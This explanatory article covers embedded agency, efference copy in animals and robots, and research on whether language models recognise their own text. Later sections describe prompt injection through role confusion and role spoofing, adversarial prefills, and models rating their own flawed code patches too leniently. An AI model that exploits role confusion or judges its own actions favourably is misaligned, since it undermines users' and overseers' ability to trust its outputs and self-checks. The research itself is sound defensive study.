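Joint AIXI is not among its own hypotheses. To include such an agent among its hypotheses, a theory has to deal with an old paradox. Suppose a program queries a perfect predictor on whether the program will output 1 with a probability above ½. The program then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so either answer is wrong.

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid the paradox by answering at random in such cases. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the same oracle. If the oracle answers yes half the time when the contrary program consults it, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability of outputting 1 is then exactly at the threshold of ½, where a random answer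 is not a mistake.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use such oracles to solve a problem that Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993. Players who learn about one another need beliefs that give some probability to what the others actually do, and each player's best strategy depends on those beliefs. Adding that strategy to the possibilities players consider changes their beliefs, which changes the best strategies again. Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to uncertainty over the whole set. A computer can approximate it by producing guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although it cannot calculate how close any guess is.

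An AIXI-like agent with access to a reflective oracle can therefore be among the things it predicts, so it no longer has any reason to treat its own actions as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. In their view, its main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory would apply to an agent that improves itself.

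Self-AIXI, a 2023 design by Catt and colleagues, replaces long-range planning with self-prediction. It has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. At each step it chooses the action that would bring the most reward if it then behaved as the second mixture predicts. Once it has learned that it always makes this improvement, its predictions of its own behavior include the improvement, so planning one more step amounts to planning two steps ahead. With enough repetition, this process should approach AIXI's unlimited planning.

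Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI reaches the best policy, but only under certain assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers possible, and Wyeth and colleagues show how to arrange this with a reflective oracle. But Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this is not enough. An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, as Self-AIXI does, can fail to reach the best policy even when its hypotheses include the truth about itself. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also finds the original assumptions unjustified, and proposes that Self-AIXI should occasionally act at random. With that change, the agent provably comes close to the best policy without extra assumptions.

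### Predicting others by predicting oneself

Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by having each hypothesis describe a whole universe that includes the agent, so an action can be evidence about everything else in that universe.

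This matters most when the universe contains similar agents. Suppose two warehouse robots always run the same program, which is equally likely to be X or Y. The probability that both run X is ½, whereas treating the robots as independent would give ½ × ½ = ¼. Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity by the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, here log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = log₂ 2, or one bit. A robot that learns it is running X then knows what the other will do, even in a situation neither has met before.

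The worked example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other player 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the opponent does, so two agents that treat their choices as interventions both defect and score 1 each.

Suppose two identical agents play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each starts with a 30% probability that its opponent is a copy of itself and 70% that it is a stranger. For simplicity, suppose each expects a stranger to cooperate half the time. If p is the probability an agent currently assigns to its opponent being a copy, cooperating has an expected score of 1 + p and defecting has an expected score of 2 − p, so cooperating is better once p exceeds ½.

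| Round | Probability of a copy | Cooperate | Defect | Both choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 30% | 1.30 | 1.70 | Defect |
| **2** | 46% | 1.46 | 1.54 | Defect |
| **3** | 63% | 1.63 | 1.37 | Cooperate |
| **4** | 77% | 1.77 | 1.23 | Cooperate |

A copy always makes the same choice as the agent and a stranger does so half the time, so each matching round doubles the odds that the other player is a copy. The agents cooperate in every round from the third on. A single mismatch would rule out a copy and make the agent defect again, which limits what a stranger could gain by matching for a while.

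The outcome depends on the starting beliefs. If each agent instead thinks that half of all strangers always defect, mutual defection can never raise its probability that the other is a copy above 46%, and the same two agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this probability should start high because a universe with two identical agents is simpler, taking roughly half as much description as one with two different agents. They also prove that a prior favouring short programs always links the agent to its world to some degree.

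An agent that keeps itself out of its model also ends up cooperating if it gives enough probability to an environment that copies its moves. But it then falsely believes that its choice causes the opponent's, and such an environment is harder to justify on grounds of simplicity than a second agent of the same kind.

These agents cannot be built as specified because they are incomputable. They must also all consult the same oracle to predict one another consistently, so part of their agreement is built in before they interact. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations will not have the true hypothesis among those they consider, and nobody has established how much of the benefit such approximations would keep.

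### When a choice is evidence

Meulemans and colleagues argue that intervening is right for an agent that is separate from the system it models. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the world, so cutting its links to the rest discards information. The two boxes appear to show the opposite because the choice there is connected to the hidden fact in a different way. Experts open the left box because they know the prize is there, but a predictor picking at random lacks that reason. Two copies of a program choose alike because they run the same code, which remains true while one of them is deciding.

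So the predictor's mistake is more in modelling itself as an expert than in conditioning. Suppose it gave equal probability to being an expert and to being a guesser. After opening the left box, it would put the chance of a prize at 75%. That is still too high, but the first time it found a frog, it would rule out the expert hypothesis, and from then on its choices would no longer be evidence about the prize. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that an agent's predictions converge on the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent as part of it.

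That guarantee covers only what the agent experiences. A robot might believe that entering the north aisle is a sign that it is in a warehouse where robots are soon scrapped. It therefore stays out of the aisle, and nothing contradicts the belief. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic, and prove that for any fixed, non-random policy, some such belief makes it look like the best available. Dualist agents can get stuck this way too, but an agent that treats its own actions as evidence about the world may also avoid an action because it seems a bad sign, even if it doesn't think the action causes harm. Random exploration can get the agent unstuck, but it may also wreck the robot.

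Cutting the link is therefore the safer choice for a program that imitates people, since its designers can rarely be sure that its model of itself is right. The program loses little when nothing else in its world runs the same program. It loses more as companies deploy many agents built on one underlying model, because each agent's choices are evidence about what the others will choose. But that evidence is only as good as the similarity between the agents. If an intruder reprograms one of two identical robots, or a fault corrupts its memory, the other robot will keep using its own plans to predict what the first will do until their behaviour visibly differs.

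## How robots learn which sensations they cause

A robot can record every command it sends to its motors, which helps it work out which sensations it caused. If its camera image shifts just after it turns the camera, the turn is the likely cause, while a shift when every motor is idle probably has another cause. Identifying the cause is harder when the robot and its surroundings move at the same time, because the image then contains the effects of both.

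### Subtracting the expected sensation

Animals have the same problem. Biologists call the sensations that an animal's own movements cause reafference, and those that come from outside exafference. Sense organs respond to both in the same way, as Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, explain, so the nervous system has to separate them afterwards. The standard account of how it does so has four steps:

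1. The brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it, the efference copy, to the areas that process sensation.
2. A forward model uses the copy to predict the sensation that the movement should cause.
3. The brain subtracts this prediction from the sensation that arrives.
4. It attributes the remainder to the outside world.

When the scene around a fly drifts, the fly reflexively turns to follow it, which keeps its view steady. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, proposed the subtraction to explain why this reflex does not pull the fly back when it turns of its own accord, even though the scene also drifts across its eyes then. They rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the apparent direction of the scene's drift. Once the fly started to turn, in either direction, it kept circling.

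Suppose the fly turns left at 10 degrees per second. Normally the scene drifts right at the same speed, as predicted, so subtracting the prediction leaves zero. With the head rotated, the scene drifts left instead, and subtracting the prediction leaves 20 degrees per second of apparent leftward drift. The reflex then turns the fly further left. If flies switched the reflex off while moving, rotating the head should not have made them circle.

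The experiment is weaker evidence for an efference copy than it seems, because a fly whose reflex was always on would also circle if its vision were reversed. Mittelstaedt himself pointed out a year later that the behaviour did not require a copy. Fukutomi and Carlson describe better evidence from crickets, which have rear hairs that detect moving air. Researchers held a cricket still and recorded from a leg nerve and a neuron that receives signals from these hairs. Bursts in the leg nerve coincided with inhibition of the neuron even though the leg was not moving, so the inhibition had to come from the motor command. However, inhibition is cruder than subtracting a specific prediction.

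Sensations that an animal causes can also be useful. Some African fish produce electric pulses that make it harder to detect other fish, but they also find objects by sensing how those objects distort the pulses. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* treats self-caused sensation as central to perception, not just as a disturbance to cancel. A robot likewise uses sensations it causes when it pushes a parcel to find out how heavy it is.

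### Why people cannot tickle themselves

The best-known human evidence comes from a tickling experiment in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999). People moved one robot arm with their left hand while a second robot arm stroked their right palm. They rated the touch as less tickly, intense and pleasant than the same touch produced by a robot on its own.

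The researchers then delayed the second arm by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Participants rated the touch as more ticklish as the delay increased from 0 to 200 milliseconds, and also when the second arm moved at an angle of 30, 60 or 90 degrees to the first. *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999) points out that the left hand made the same movement and the right palm felt the same touch in every condition. Only the timing or direction of the touch relative to the movement changed, which suggests that the brain predicts when and where a touch will occur.

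People can also learn a new delay. Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019), in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, had 30 people tap a sensor with one index finger, which made a device tap their other index finger. Normally an immediate tap feels weaker than an identical tap that the person didn't cause, but a tap delayed by 100 milliseconds does not. After 500 taps with that delay, the delayed tap felt weaker than before and the immediate one felt stronger. In a follow-up with two other groups, 50 delayed taps were enough to make the delayed touch feel measurably weaker.

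Researchers disagree about how closely a touch must match the prediction to feel weaker. *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation* describes a model in which it must match in both space and time. But *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* reports that people felt another person's tickling less strongly when they were making tickling movements themselves. Their own movements should not have let them predict the other person's touch, so the paper proposes a more general inhibition. A robot that reduced its sensitivity whenever it moved would also miss outside events.

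### A robot arm with a noisy camera

A robot that does the subtraction explicitly also needs a rule for how large a remainder to ignore. Suppose the delivery robot sends its arm a command, and its forward model predicts that a marker on the gripper will move 50 mm. The camera's measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If the measured movement is within 4 mm of the prediction, the robot attributes the movement entirely to itself. Otherwise, it concludes that something outside interfered.

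If nobody touches the arm but the camera measures 55 mm, the remainder is 5 mm and the robot wrongly blames the world. This is a false "other". If somebody pushes the arm 3 mm further and the camera measures 52 mm, the remainder is 2 mm and the robot wrongly takes all the credit, a false "self". A higher threshold makes the first error rarer and the second more common:

| Threshold | False "other" when nobody interferes | False "self" after a 3 mm push | False "self" after an 8 mm push |
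|---|---|---|---|
| **4 mm** | 4.6% | 69% | 2.3% |
| **6 mm** | 0.3% | 93% | 16% |

At ten checks a second, the 4 mm threshold gives a false alarm about every two seconds. Averaging four readings would halve the noise if their errors were independent. The robot could then lower its threshold to 2 mm with the same rate of false alarms, and would miss a lasting 3 mm push only 16% of the time. However, each decision would take four times as long.

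Averaging readings doesn't help if the forward model is wrong. If the robot is holding a heavy parcel that the model doesn't account for, its arm may move only 45 mm. With single readings and the 4 mm threshold, the robot would wrongly attribute the discrepancy to the environment 69% of the time, and averaging would make this error more frequent.

### Recognising a body by its timing

A robot that doesn't yet have a forward model can start learning which sensations it causes from timing alone. In *Self-detection in robots*, Stoytchev (2011) put six coloured markers on a robot arm and filmed it making 500 random movements over about 45 minutes. For each movement, a program measured the time between the command and the first visible motion. The most common delay was about 1.03 seconds, mostly because the arm's controller was slow.

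The robot then accepted any motion within 25% of an average delay of 1.035 seconds, a window from 0.776 to 1.294 seconds after a command. The program kept two scores for each marker:

necessity = movements inside the window ÷ commands sent

sufficiency = movements inside the window ÷ all movements of the marker

A marker counted as "self" if its necessity and sufficiency scores were both above 0.75. The two scores help avoid different mistakes. A flag that flaps constantly may move after every command, but its sufficiency is low because most of its movements fall outside the time window following a command. Stoytchev had to calculate necessity separately for each type of command, because a marker on the shoulder doesn't move when only the wrist does.

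Stoytchev tested the method by adding footage of a second, independently moving arm to the video. All six of the robot's own markers scored above 0.9 on both measures, while none of the other arm's markers scored above 0.23 on either. The other arm's sufficiency scores were between 0.10 and 0.13, which is about what chance would produce because the window covers roughly a tenth of the five seconds between commands.

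The robot also watched a television showing its own movements live. Once the program allowed for markers that went off the screen, it classified five of the six images as "self". This was the intended result, because a robot can use such an image to guide its hand. But it means that "self" here includes anything that moves in time with the robot, whether or not it is attached.

### Learning the shape of the body

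A robot can use timing to identify a body part, but it needs a self-model to predict where that part will go. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure and used the result to walk. According to The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot*, the robot moves at random, records two tilt angles, and generates several self-models that could explain them. It then performs the movement for which the models' predictions differ most, and keeps the models that predict the outcome best.

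For example, suppose one model has four complete legs and another has a broken one. The robot can probably tell which is more accurate by making a movement that should tilt its body by 2 degrees under one model and 15 under the other, but not by making one that should tilt it by 5 degrees under both. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its self-models and found another way to walk. Choosing movements carefully reduces the number needed, which matters for a damaged planetary rover. Bongard told Scientific American that a rover attempting hundreds of thousands of trials might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

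The robot treats a lasting prediction error as a change in its body. This is correct when it has lost part of a leg, but if someone tilted the floor, a robot with only two tilt readings might revise its model of an undamaged leg.

Later self-models use cameras. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to predict, from a robot's joint positions, whether its body occupies a given point in space. The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace, and the robot could use it to plan movements and to detect and locate damage. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) describes a similar method for two four-jointed arms, which learned their shapes from video of their own random movements.

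These methods assume that the robot is the only body in view. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. A fixed camera films the robot beside a person or another robot, and software extracts the two outlines without labeling which is the robot's. Given the robot's joint angles and heading at one moment, the program learns to distinguish outlines recorded at that moment from outlines recorded at other moments. The other body moves independently, so its outline doesn't help with this task, and the program gradually learns to rely on the robot's outline.

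On new pictures, the program chose correctly 99.69% of the time when the robot was beside a real person and 99.50% when it was beside an identical robot in simulation. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, two general-purpose models given the same scenes and joint angles, scored between 43% and 63%, where guessing would score 50%.

The researchers then used the chosen outlines to train a three-dimensional self-model. Using this model, the robot brought its hand within 100 mm of a small lamp, close enough to switch it on, in 44 of 50 trials. The researchers also deliberately swapped some outlines to test how much mistakes in the first stage mattered. The overlap between the predicted and actual body, where 1 is perfect, was 0.90 with the program's own choices, 0.87 when 90% of outlines were correct, and 0.52 when 60% were. Even mild corruption produced a ghostly extra body around the other figure.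 A robot that sometimes mistakes another body for its own therefore builds the mistake into its self-model and then plans its movements with that model.

This method compares the camera image with joint sensor readings, not with motor commands. If somebody pushes the robot's arm, the joint angles and the image still match. The robot correctly identifies the arm as its own but can't tell who moved it, so it would still need the efference copy.

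### Copies, tools and faulty sensors

Stoytchev also tested an arm that copied the robot's movements 0.66 seconds later. If the robot had already learned its own delay, this arm was easier to tell from its own than an independently moving one, because the copy started moving about 1.7 seconds after each command, well outside the window. But if the robot learned its delay while the other arm was copying it, it estimated 1.36 seconds, between the true delays of the two arms. The resulting window would run from 1.02 to 1.70 seconds, with the robot's own movements at one edge and the copy's at the other. Even a robot with the right delay would classify a copy's movements as its own if the copy lagged by less than about a quarter of a second.

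Stoytchev argues that independent robots would never copy each other for long. That is reasonable for coincidences, but an outsider can copy a robot on purpose, and two warehouse robots running the same program may move together unintentionally. The 2026 humanoid study doesn't test this case, because its simulated robots took up unrelated poses. If both had held the same pose and faced the same way, their outlines would have matched either robot's joint angles equally well. Adding small random movements to each robot's commands could help tell them apart, at least if neither robot could copy the other's.

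Delays can also change. Stoytchev's robot learns its delay once and never updates it, so if a faster controller cut the delay to half a second, the robot would classify its whole arm as "other". A robot that kept relearning its delay, as people do, would avoid this mistake, but an outsider could then teach it a false delay by introducing it gradually.

The timing test also counts tools and other held objects as part of the body, because they move with the arm. This helps the robot avoid collisions. Suppose a parcel moves with each of 100 commands and the robot then puts it on a shelf. The parcel's sufficiency stays at 1 because it no longer moves, and its necessity falls only as the robot issues more commands. If all commands are of one type, the parcel remains "self" until the 34th command after its release, when its necessity falls to 100 ÷ 134, or about 0.746. Scoring only recent movements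 would shorten this delay.

A sensor fault can look just like an outside event. If the camera slips and the marker appears 8 mm too far along, the remainder is the same as after an 8 mm push. In Stoytchev's television test, for example, the sixth marker's colour blended into the wall on the screen, which made the marker hard to track. It scored only 0.64 for sufficiency, so the robot classified an image of its own arm as "other".

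How easily a robot can detect interference with its commands depends on where the interference happens. If an intruder drives the motors directly by radio, the robot has no efference copy (its internal copy of the motor command), so the forward model predicts no movement and the robot correctly attributes the movement to an outside cause. If the intruder instead changes the command before the robot copies it, the prediction matches the movement and the robot classifies the action as its own. An intruder who can read the commands and imitate the forward model can also replace the camera's image with the predicted one. The difference between the predicted and received images is then close to zero, whatever the arm is doing.

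## Whether language models recognise their own text

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token it produces joins the text from which it predicts the following one, so the model reads its own output as it writes. To avoid the mistake of the predictor with the two boxes, it can't treat the words it chose in the same way as words that came from outside.

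### One stream divided by tags

Suppose a language model plans the delivery robot's work. It receives the warehouse's standing instructions, a manager's request, a supplier's web page, and its own reasoning and past replies. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that all of this reaches the model as one continuous stream of tokens. The robot's camera and motors use different wires, but only role tags separate the sources in this stream.

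A role tag is a marker that the software running the model puts around each message. The usual roles are system (the developer's instructions), user, tool (outside material such as web pages), reasoning, and assistant (the model's replies). A message's role also determines how much authority it has. The model should carry out the manager's request but treat a request on the supplier's web page only as information. It should act on its own reasoning without checking its source.

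Reading the tags should be easy, because the software builds them from special tokens that never occur inside a message. The model only has to find the most recent such token and read the role that follows. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a network with only two layers could do this. But training doesn't force a model to learn this rule, because in ordinary conversations the content usually indicates the role too. Short instructions tend to come from users and blocks of formatted data from tools, so a model that guesses from content will almost always be right.

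### When style and tag disagree

Ye and colleagues tested which cue models follow by building role probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. In real conversations, reasoning nearly always has both a reasoning tag and a reasoning style, so a probe trained on them could learn to recognise style alone. The researchers therefore wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of the five tags in turn and trained the probe to name the tag from the activations. Because the wording was the same in all five versions, the probe could rely only on the tag's effect on the activations.

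They applied the probe to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it read a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the average probability of being reasoning was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's replies. The figure for the reasoning was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. Even inside user tags, the probe gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text. Text that sounds like the model's reasoning therefore registers as its reasoning, whatever the tag. The same happened with other roles. In four models, text written by users kept a 76–88% probability of being user text when tagged as tool output.

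Ye and colleagues conclude that models represent "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as one internal feature, and that the style outweighs the tag when they conflict. An attacker who can place text where a model will read it can exploit this.

The tags have some effect, or the researchers could not have trained the probe. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, measured that effect with neutral descriptions that didn't sound like any role. They gave each text to 25 open-weight models as an assistant, user or system message. In 13 models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. When asked who wrote the message, seven of these 13 also answered "you" more often for the assistant version, and none of the other 12 did. If the models' activations and answers were unrelated, this pattern would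 have a probability of 0.4%.

Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven models, including gpt-oss-20b, the model from the gardening test. Replacing a few of the mark's values with those from the user version made the model stop claiming the message as its own, and the reverse edit made it claim a user's message more often. The tag seems able to determine whether a model claims a message when no other cue conflicts with it, but not when the style strongly suggests a different author.

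Even then, the mark can depend on incidental formatting. When Qwen3.8-27B answered without written reasoning, it claimed assistant messages as its own with a probability of 79%. The probability fell to 10% when the researchers left out an empty reasoning block that the software normally adds to such messages. The test also covers only roles, because the models had written none of the texts they claimed.

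Edelman and colleagues found that models mix cues from content and formatting in different proportions. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading content helped very little against misleading formatting, and training against misleading formatting did not help with misleading content. As a defence, they propose training a role probe on conversations made of random tokens and raising an alarm if the probe assigns part of a message to a role other than its true one, which the software always has on record. In their tests, this separated clean messages from disguised ones almost perfectly, but it cannot detect a harmful instruction that isn't disguised as another role.

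Other researchers have tried to make the source of a token harder to overlook. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of all tokens that count as data. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model, so the same word has a different representation in an instruction than in a web page. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) instead leaves a fixed gap in the position numbers between system and user text. Both methods mark every token with its source, so the model doesn't have to look back for a tag. The model still has to learn to use the mark through fine-tuning.

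### Lower entropy on its own text

A model might also recognise its own writing without any tag. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of this in how certain a model is about the next token, which they measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p_v ln p_v

Here p_v is the probability the model gives to token v, and the sum runs over every token in its vocabulary. The entropy is about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) when two tokens have a probability of 50% each, and about 0.06 nats when they have 99% and 1%.

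Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text. These texts differ in many ways besides their author, so five models also answered the same 20 questions. Llama then read all the answers under an assistant tag, under a user tag and with no tags. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and the gap was widest under the assistant tag. When each of the five models read all the answers under the assistant tag, each had its lowest entropy on its own, which suggests that Llama's result wasn't just due to its answers being easier to predict.

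A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the post-training that turns it into an assistant. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy when reading Llama's answers as when reading anyone else's. This makes sense, because a base model learns from text it did not help produce and cannot influence. The entropy difference also grew with model size, from essentially none at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

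The developers of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, published a copy from each stage of its training, so G. and Lindsey could see when the effect appears:

| Training so far | Own text under the assistant tag | Own text under the user tag or no tag |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | Essentially no difference from others' text | Essentially no difference |
| **Imitating example replies** | Lower entropy than others' text | Higher entropy |
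| **Learning which of two replies people prefer** | Lower | Lower |
| **Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers** | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most |

The model first recognises its text only where it expects to find it, and later elsewhere too. The second and third stages use replies that the model did not generate during that training, so it doesn't need practice with its own output to develop the effect. G. and Lindsey find this surprising and cannot fully explain it.

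### The part that surprise plays

One cause resembles the robot's comparison of a predicted movement with a measured one. The model has just predicted the next token, so it can register how unlikely the token that arrives was. A token's surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. G. and Lindsey added single tokens of varying surprise to fixed contexts and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The results lay roughly on a straight line:

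(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it, and S the token's surprise. The slope a was similar in the base model and the assistant, so in both, a token more surprising than expected raises entropy. The constant β was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in a chat. If β were −0.3, a token exactly as surprising as expected would reduce entropy by 30%. When the model samples from its own predictions, the average surprise equals the entropy, so its own text in a chat tends to keep entropy falling. Another author's text is likely to contain more surprises, which push entropy back up.

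The researchers also altered the activations that track surprise. Pushing them towards high surprise raised the model's entropy, and pushing them towards low surprise reduced it, so surprise is at least part of the cause. Changing the model's internal representation of entropy itself made almost no difference.

A model also predicts famous passages well, because it has memorised them, so a small surprise does not prove that the model wrote the text. Similarly, a small remainder does not prove that the robot moved its own arm.

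### Reporting that someone else began the answer

A prefill is text that someone else writes in the model's turn of a conversation. The model then continues as if it had written that text itself. G. and Lindsey used prefills to test whether Llama can report them when asked, and whether its report depends on the same surprise signal.

The researchers relied on the fact that Llama settles on a topic before it writes anything. In 50 answers to a prompt such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", its answers covered far fewer topics than its base version's did. The researchers took the opening "Haggis is" from Llama's answer to a request to describe haggis and used it to start an answer to the food prompt. Llama's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the same opening followed the request to describe haggis. The opening was in Llama's style, but it was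 not what Llama had been about to write in answer to the food prompt.

In the next experiment, they told Llama that there was a 50% chance of a prefill, and asked it to answer the question and then judge whether the opening of its answer had been prefilled. They focused on five topics where it detected short prefills reliably, with probabilities between 56% and 99%. Then they replaced the intermediate results that Llama had stored while reading the question with those from the matching specific request, so that a stored request for haggis, for example, agreed with the answer about haggis. The probability that Llama reported a prefill fell to 16% for one topic and below 1% for the other four. For all eight topics they tried, the opposite replacement could make Llama report a prefill when it had written the answer freely.

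The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after Llama had finished the answer and was about to judge it, so Llama compares the answer with its stored intention only when it needs to report. The researchers also split the effect of the replacement into the part that overlaps with the model's representations of surprise and entropy, and the rest. The overlapping part did not change the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. The explicit report and the drop in entropy therefore depend on different mechanisms, at least in this model and with these simple prompts. G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose own text alternates with large amounts of text from tools.

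### Which character counts as the author

A system message can also make Llama write as a pirate or a librarian, which makes it less clear which text counts as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama summarise 30 news articles in each of 22 such personas. Llama then read the summaries, either in one of these personas or as its default persona, the Assistant, and answered whether it had written them.

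As the Assistant, the model gave a probability of about 85–88% that it had written its own ordinary summaries. It had also written the librarian's and the pirate's summaries, but gave 89% for the librarian's and only 5% for the pirate's. It gave low probabilities for summaries by people and for memorised passages. Its entropy was very low when reading the memorised passages, so its answers cannot depend on low entropy alone. But it gave about the same probability for its base version's summaries as for its own. Its answers seem to depend more on whether the Assistant could have written a text than on whether it did.

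The Assistant also influences which texts other personas claim to have written. For a distinctive persona, such as a pirate or a dragon, the best predictor of whether it claimed a text was how far its entropy on the text fell below the Assistant's. G. also tried 22 other personas as the reference. For seven of the eight most distinctive readers, the Assistant ranked among the three best references, but for readers close to the Assistant, such as the librarian, it ranked between 15th and 22nd. G. suggests that the model compares two explanations: that its current persona wrote the text, or that the Assistant did. This would fit the correlations, but nobody has found a mechanism that makes this comparison.

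In the same model, G. pushed activations in an early group of layers along a direction linked to entropy. A strong push one way made Llama say it had written nearly every summary, including those by people, and a strong push the other way made it deny writing nearly all of them. Entropy-related signals therefore influence explicit answers about a separate text, though they did not determine the prefill verdict. The model probably uses different mechanisms for the two questions, even though both are about authorship.

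### Claiming and disowning inserted text

Models report much less reliably when the inserted text (a prefill) leads them to do something harmful. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 1,085 harmful requests, with and without a prefill. They then asked the models, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", a question from the test of intended and unintended output in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). On average, the models still claimed to have intended 25.3% of the replies in which the prefill had changed whether they refused.

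That rate means little without the rate for untouched replies, because a model that disowned every reply would score perfectly. The best model by this comparison, Qwen3-14B, claimed about 87% of its untouched replies and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters claimed both kinds at similar rates or claimed the prefilled replies more often.

Much of the remaining ability comes from recognising harm. When the models disowned a reply, they often cited policies or failed safety protocols. When the researchers disabled the internal feature behind refusals in six models, the difference between prefilled and untouched replies shrank to nearly zero in all six. Removing a random feature also reduced the difference in four of the models, so refusal is not the whole explanation. With harmless, irrelevant prefills, the Qwen models claimed prefilled and untouched replies as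 their own at almost the same rate, so they had apparently been detecting harm rather than detecting that someone else had started the reply. The Gemma models, however, distinguished harmless prefills at least as well as harmful ones.

Low entropy on a model's own text is compatible with a 25.3% claim rate on prefilled text. Researchers calculate entropy from the model's predictions over many tokens, and the model doesn't necessarily use that information when someone asks it a question. Llama's prefill verdict bypassed it, and Nguyen and colleagues' models relied heavily on refusal. A prefilled reply is also only partly foreign. The model writes everything after the opening, so most of the reply may be its own by the time it answers the question.

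Other studies also find information in a model's activations that its answers don't reflect. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use a model's activations to distinguish the model's news summaries from human ones. But in *Know Thyself?* (2025), most of the ten models scored below a 90% baseline when asked whether they had written a text, and they rarely answered yes. They did little better than chance at naming which of the ten had written it. Telling one model from another is harder than telling a model from a person, which may partly explain why Llama did so much better in G.'s test.

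The wording of the question also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues instead asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?", three Qwen models nearly always said no, with or without a prefill. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) measures unprompted reactions to altered answers because other research found that models tend to say yes when asked whether they detected something. Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine models to answer the first question correctly. All those with at least 8 billion parameters improved, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering, and most of the models became more likely to go along with a harmful prefill.

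*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some frontier models notice inserted text in some settings but not others. This makes safety tests that rely on prefills harder to interpret.

### Leniency towards its own actions

Recognising its own work can make a model a worse judge of it. Companies often ask a model to check code it has just written or to rate the risk of an action it has just taken. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of asking ten models to do this. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other two, the model rated the action either in the same reply that produced it or in its next reply.

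One test used patches, which are proposed corrections to software, and automated tests established which ones worked. The researchers measured how well a model's ratings separated good patches from bad by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the figure was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in its next reply and 0.89 in the same reply. At 0.89, the model would put about one pair in ten in the wrong order, compared with one in a hundred at 0.99. Its ratings rose mostly for bad patches.

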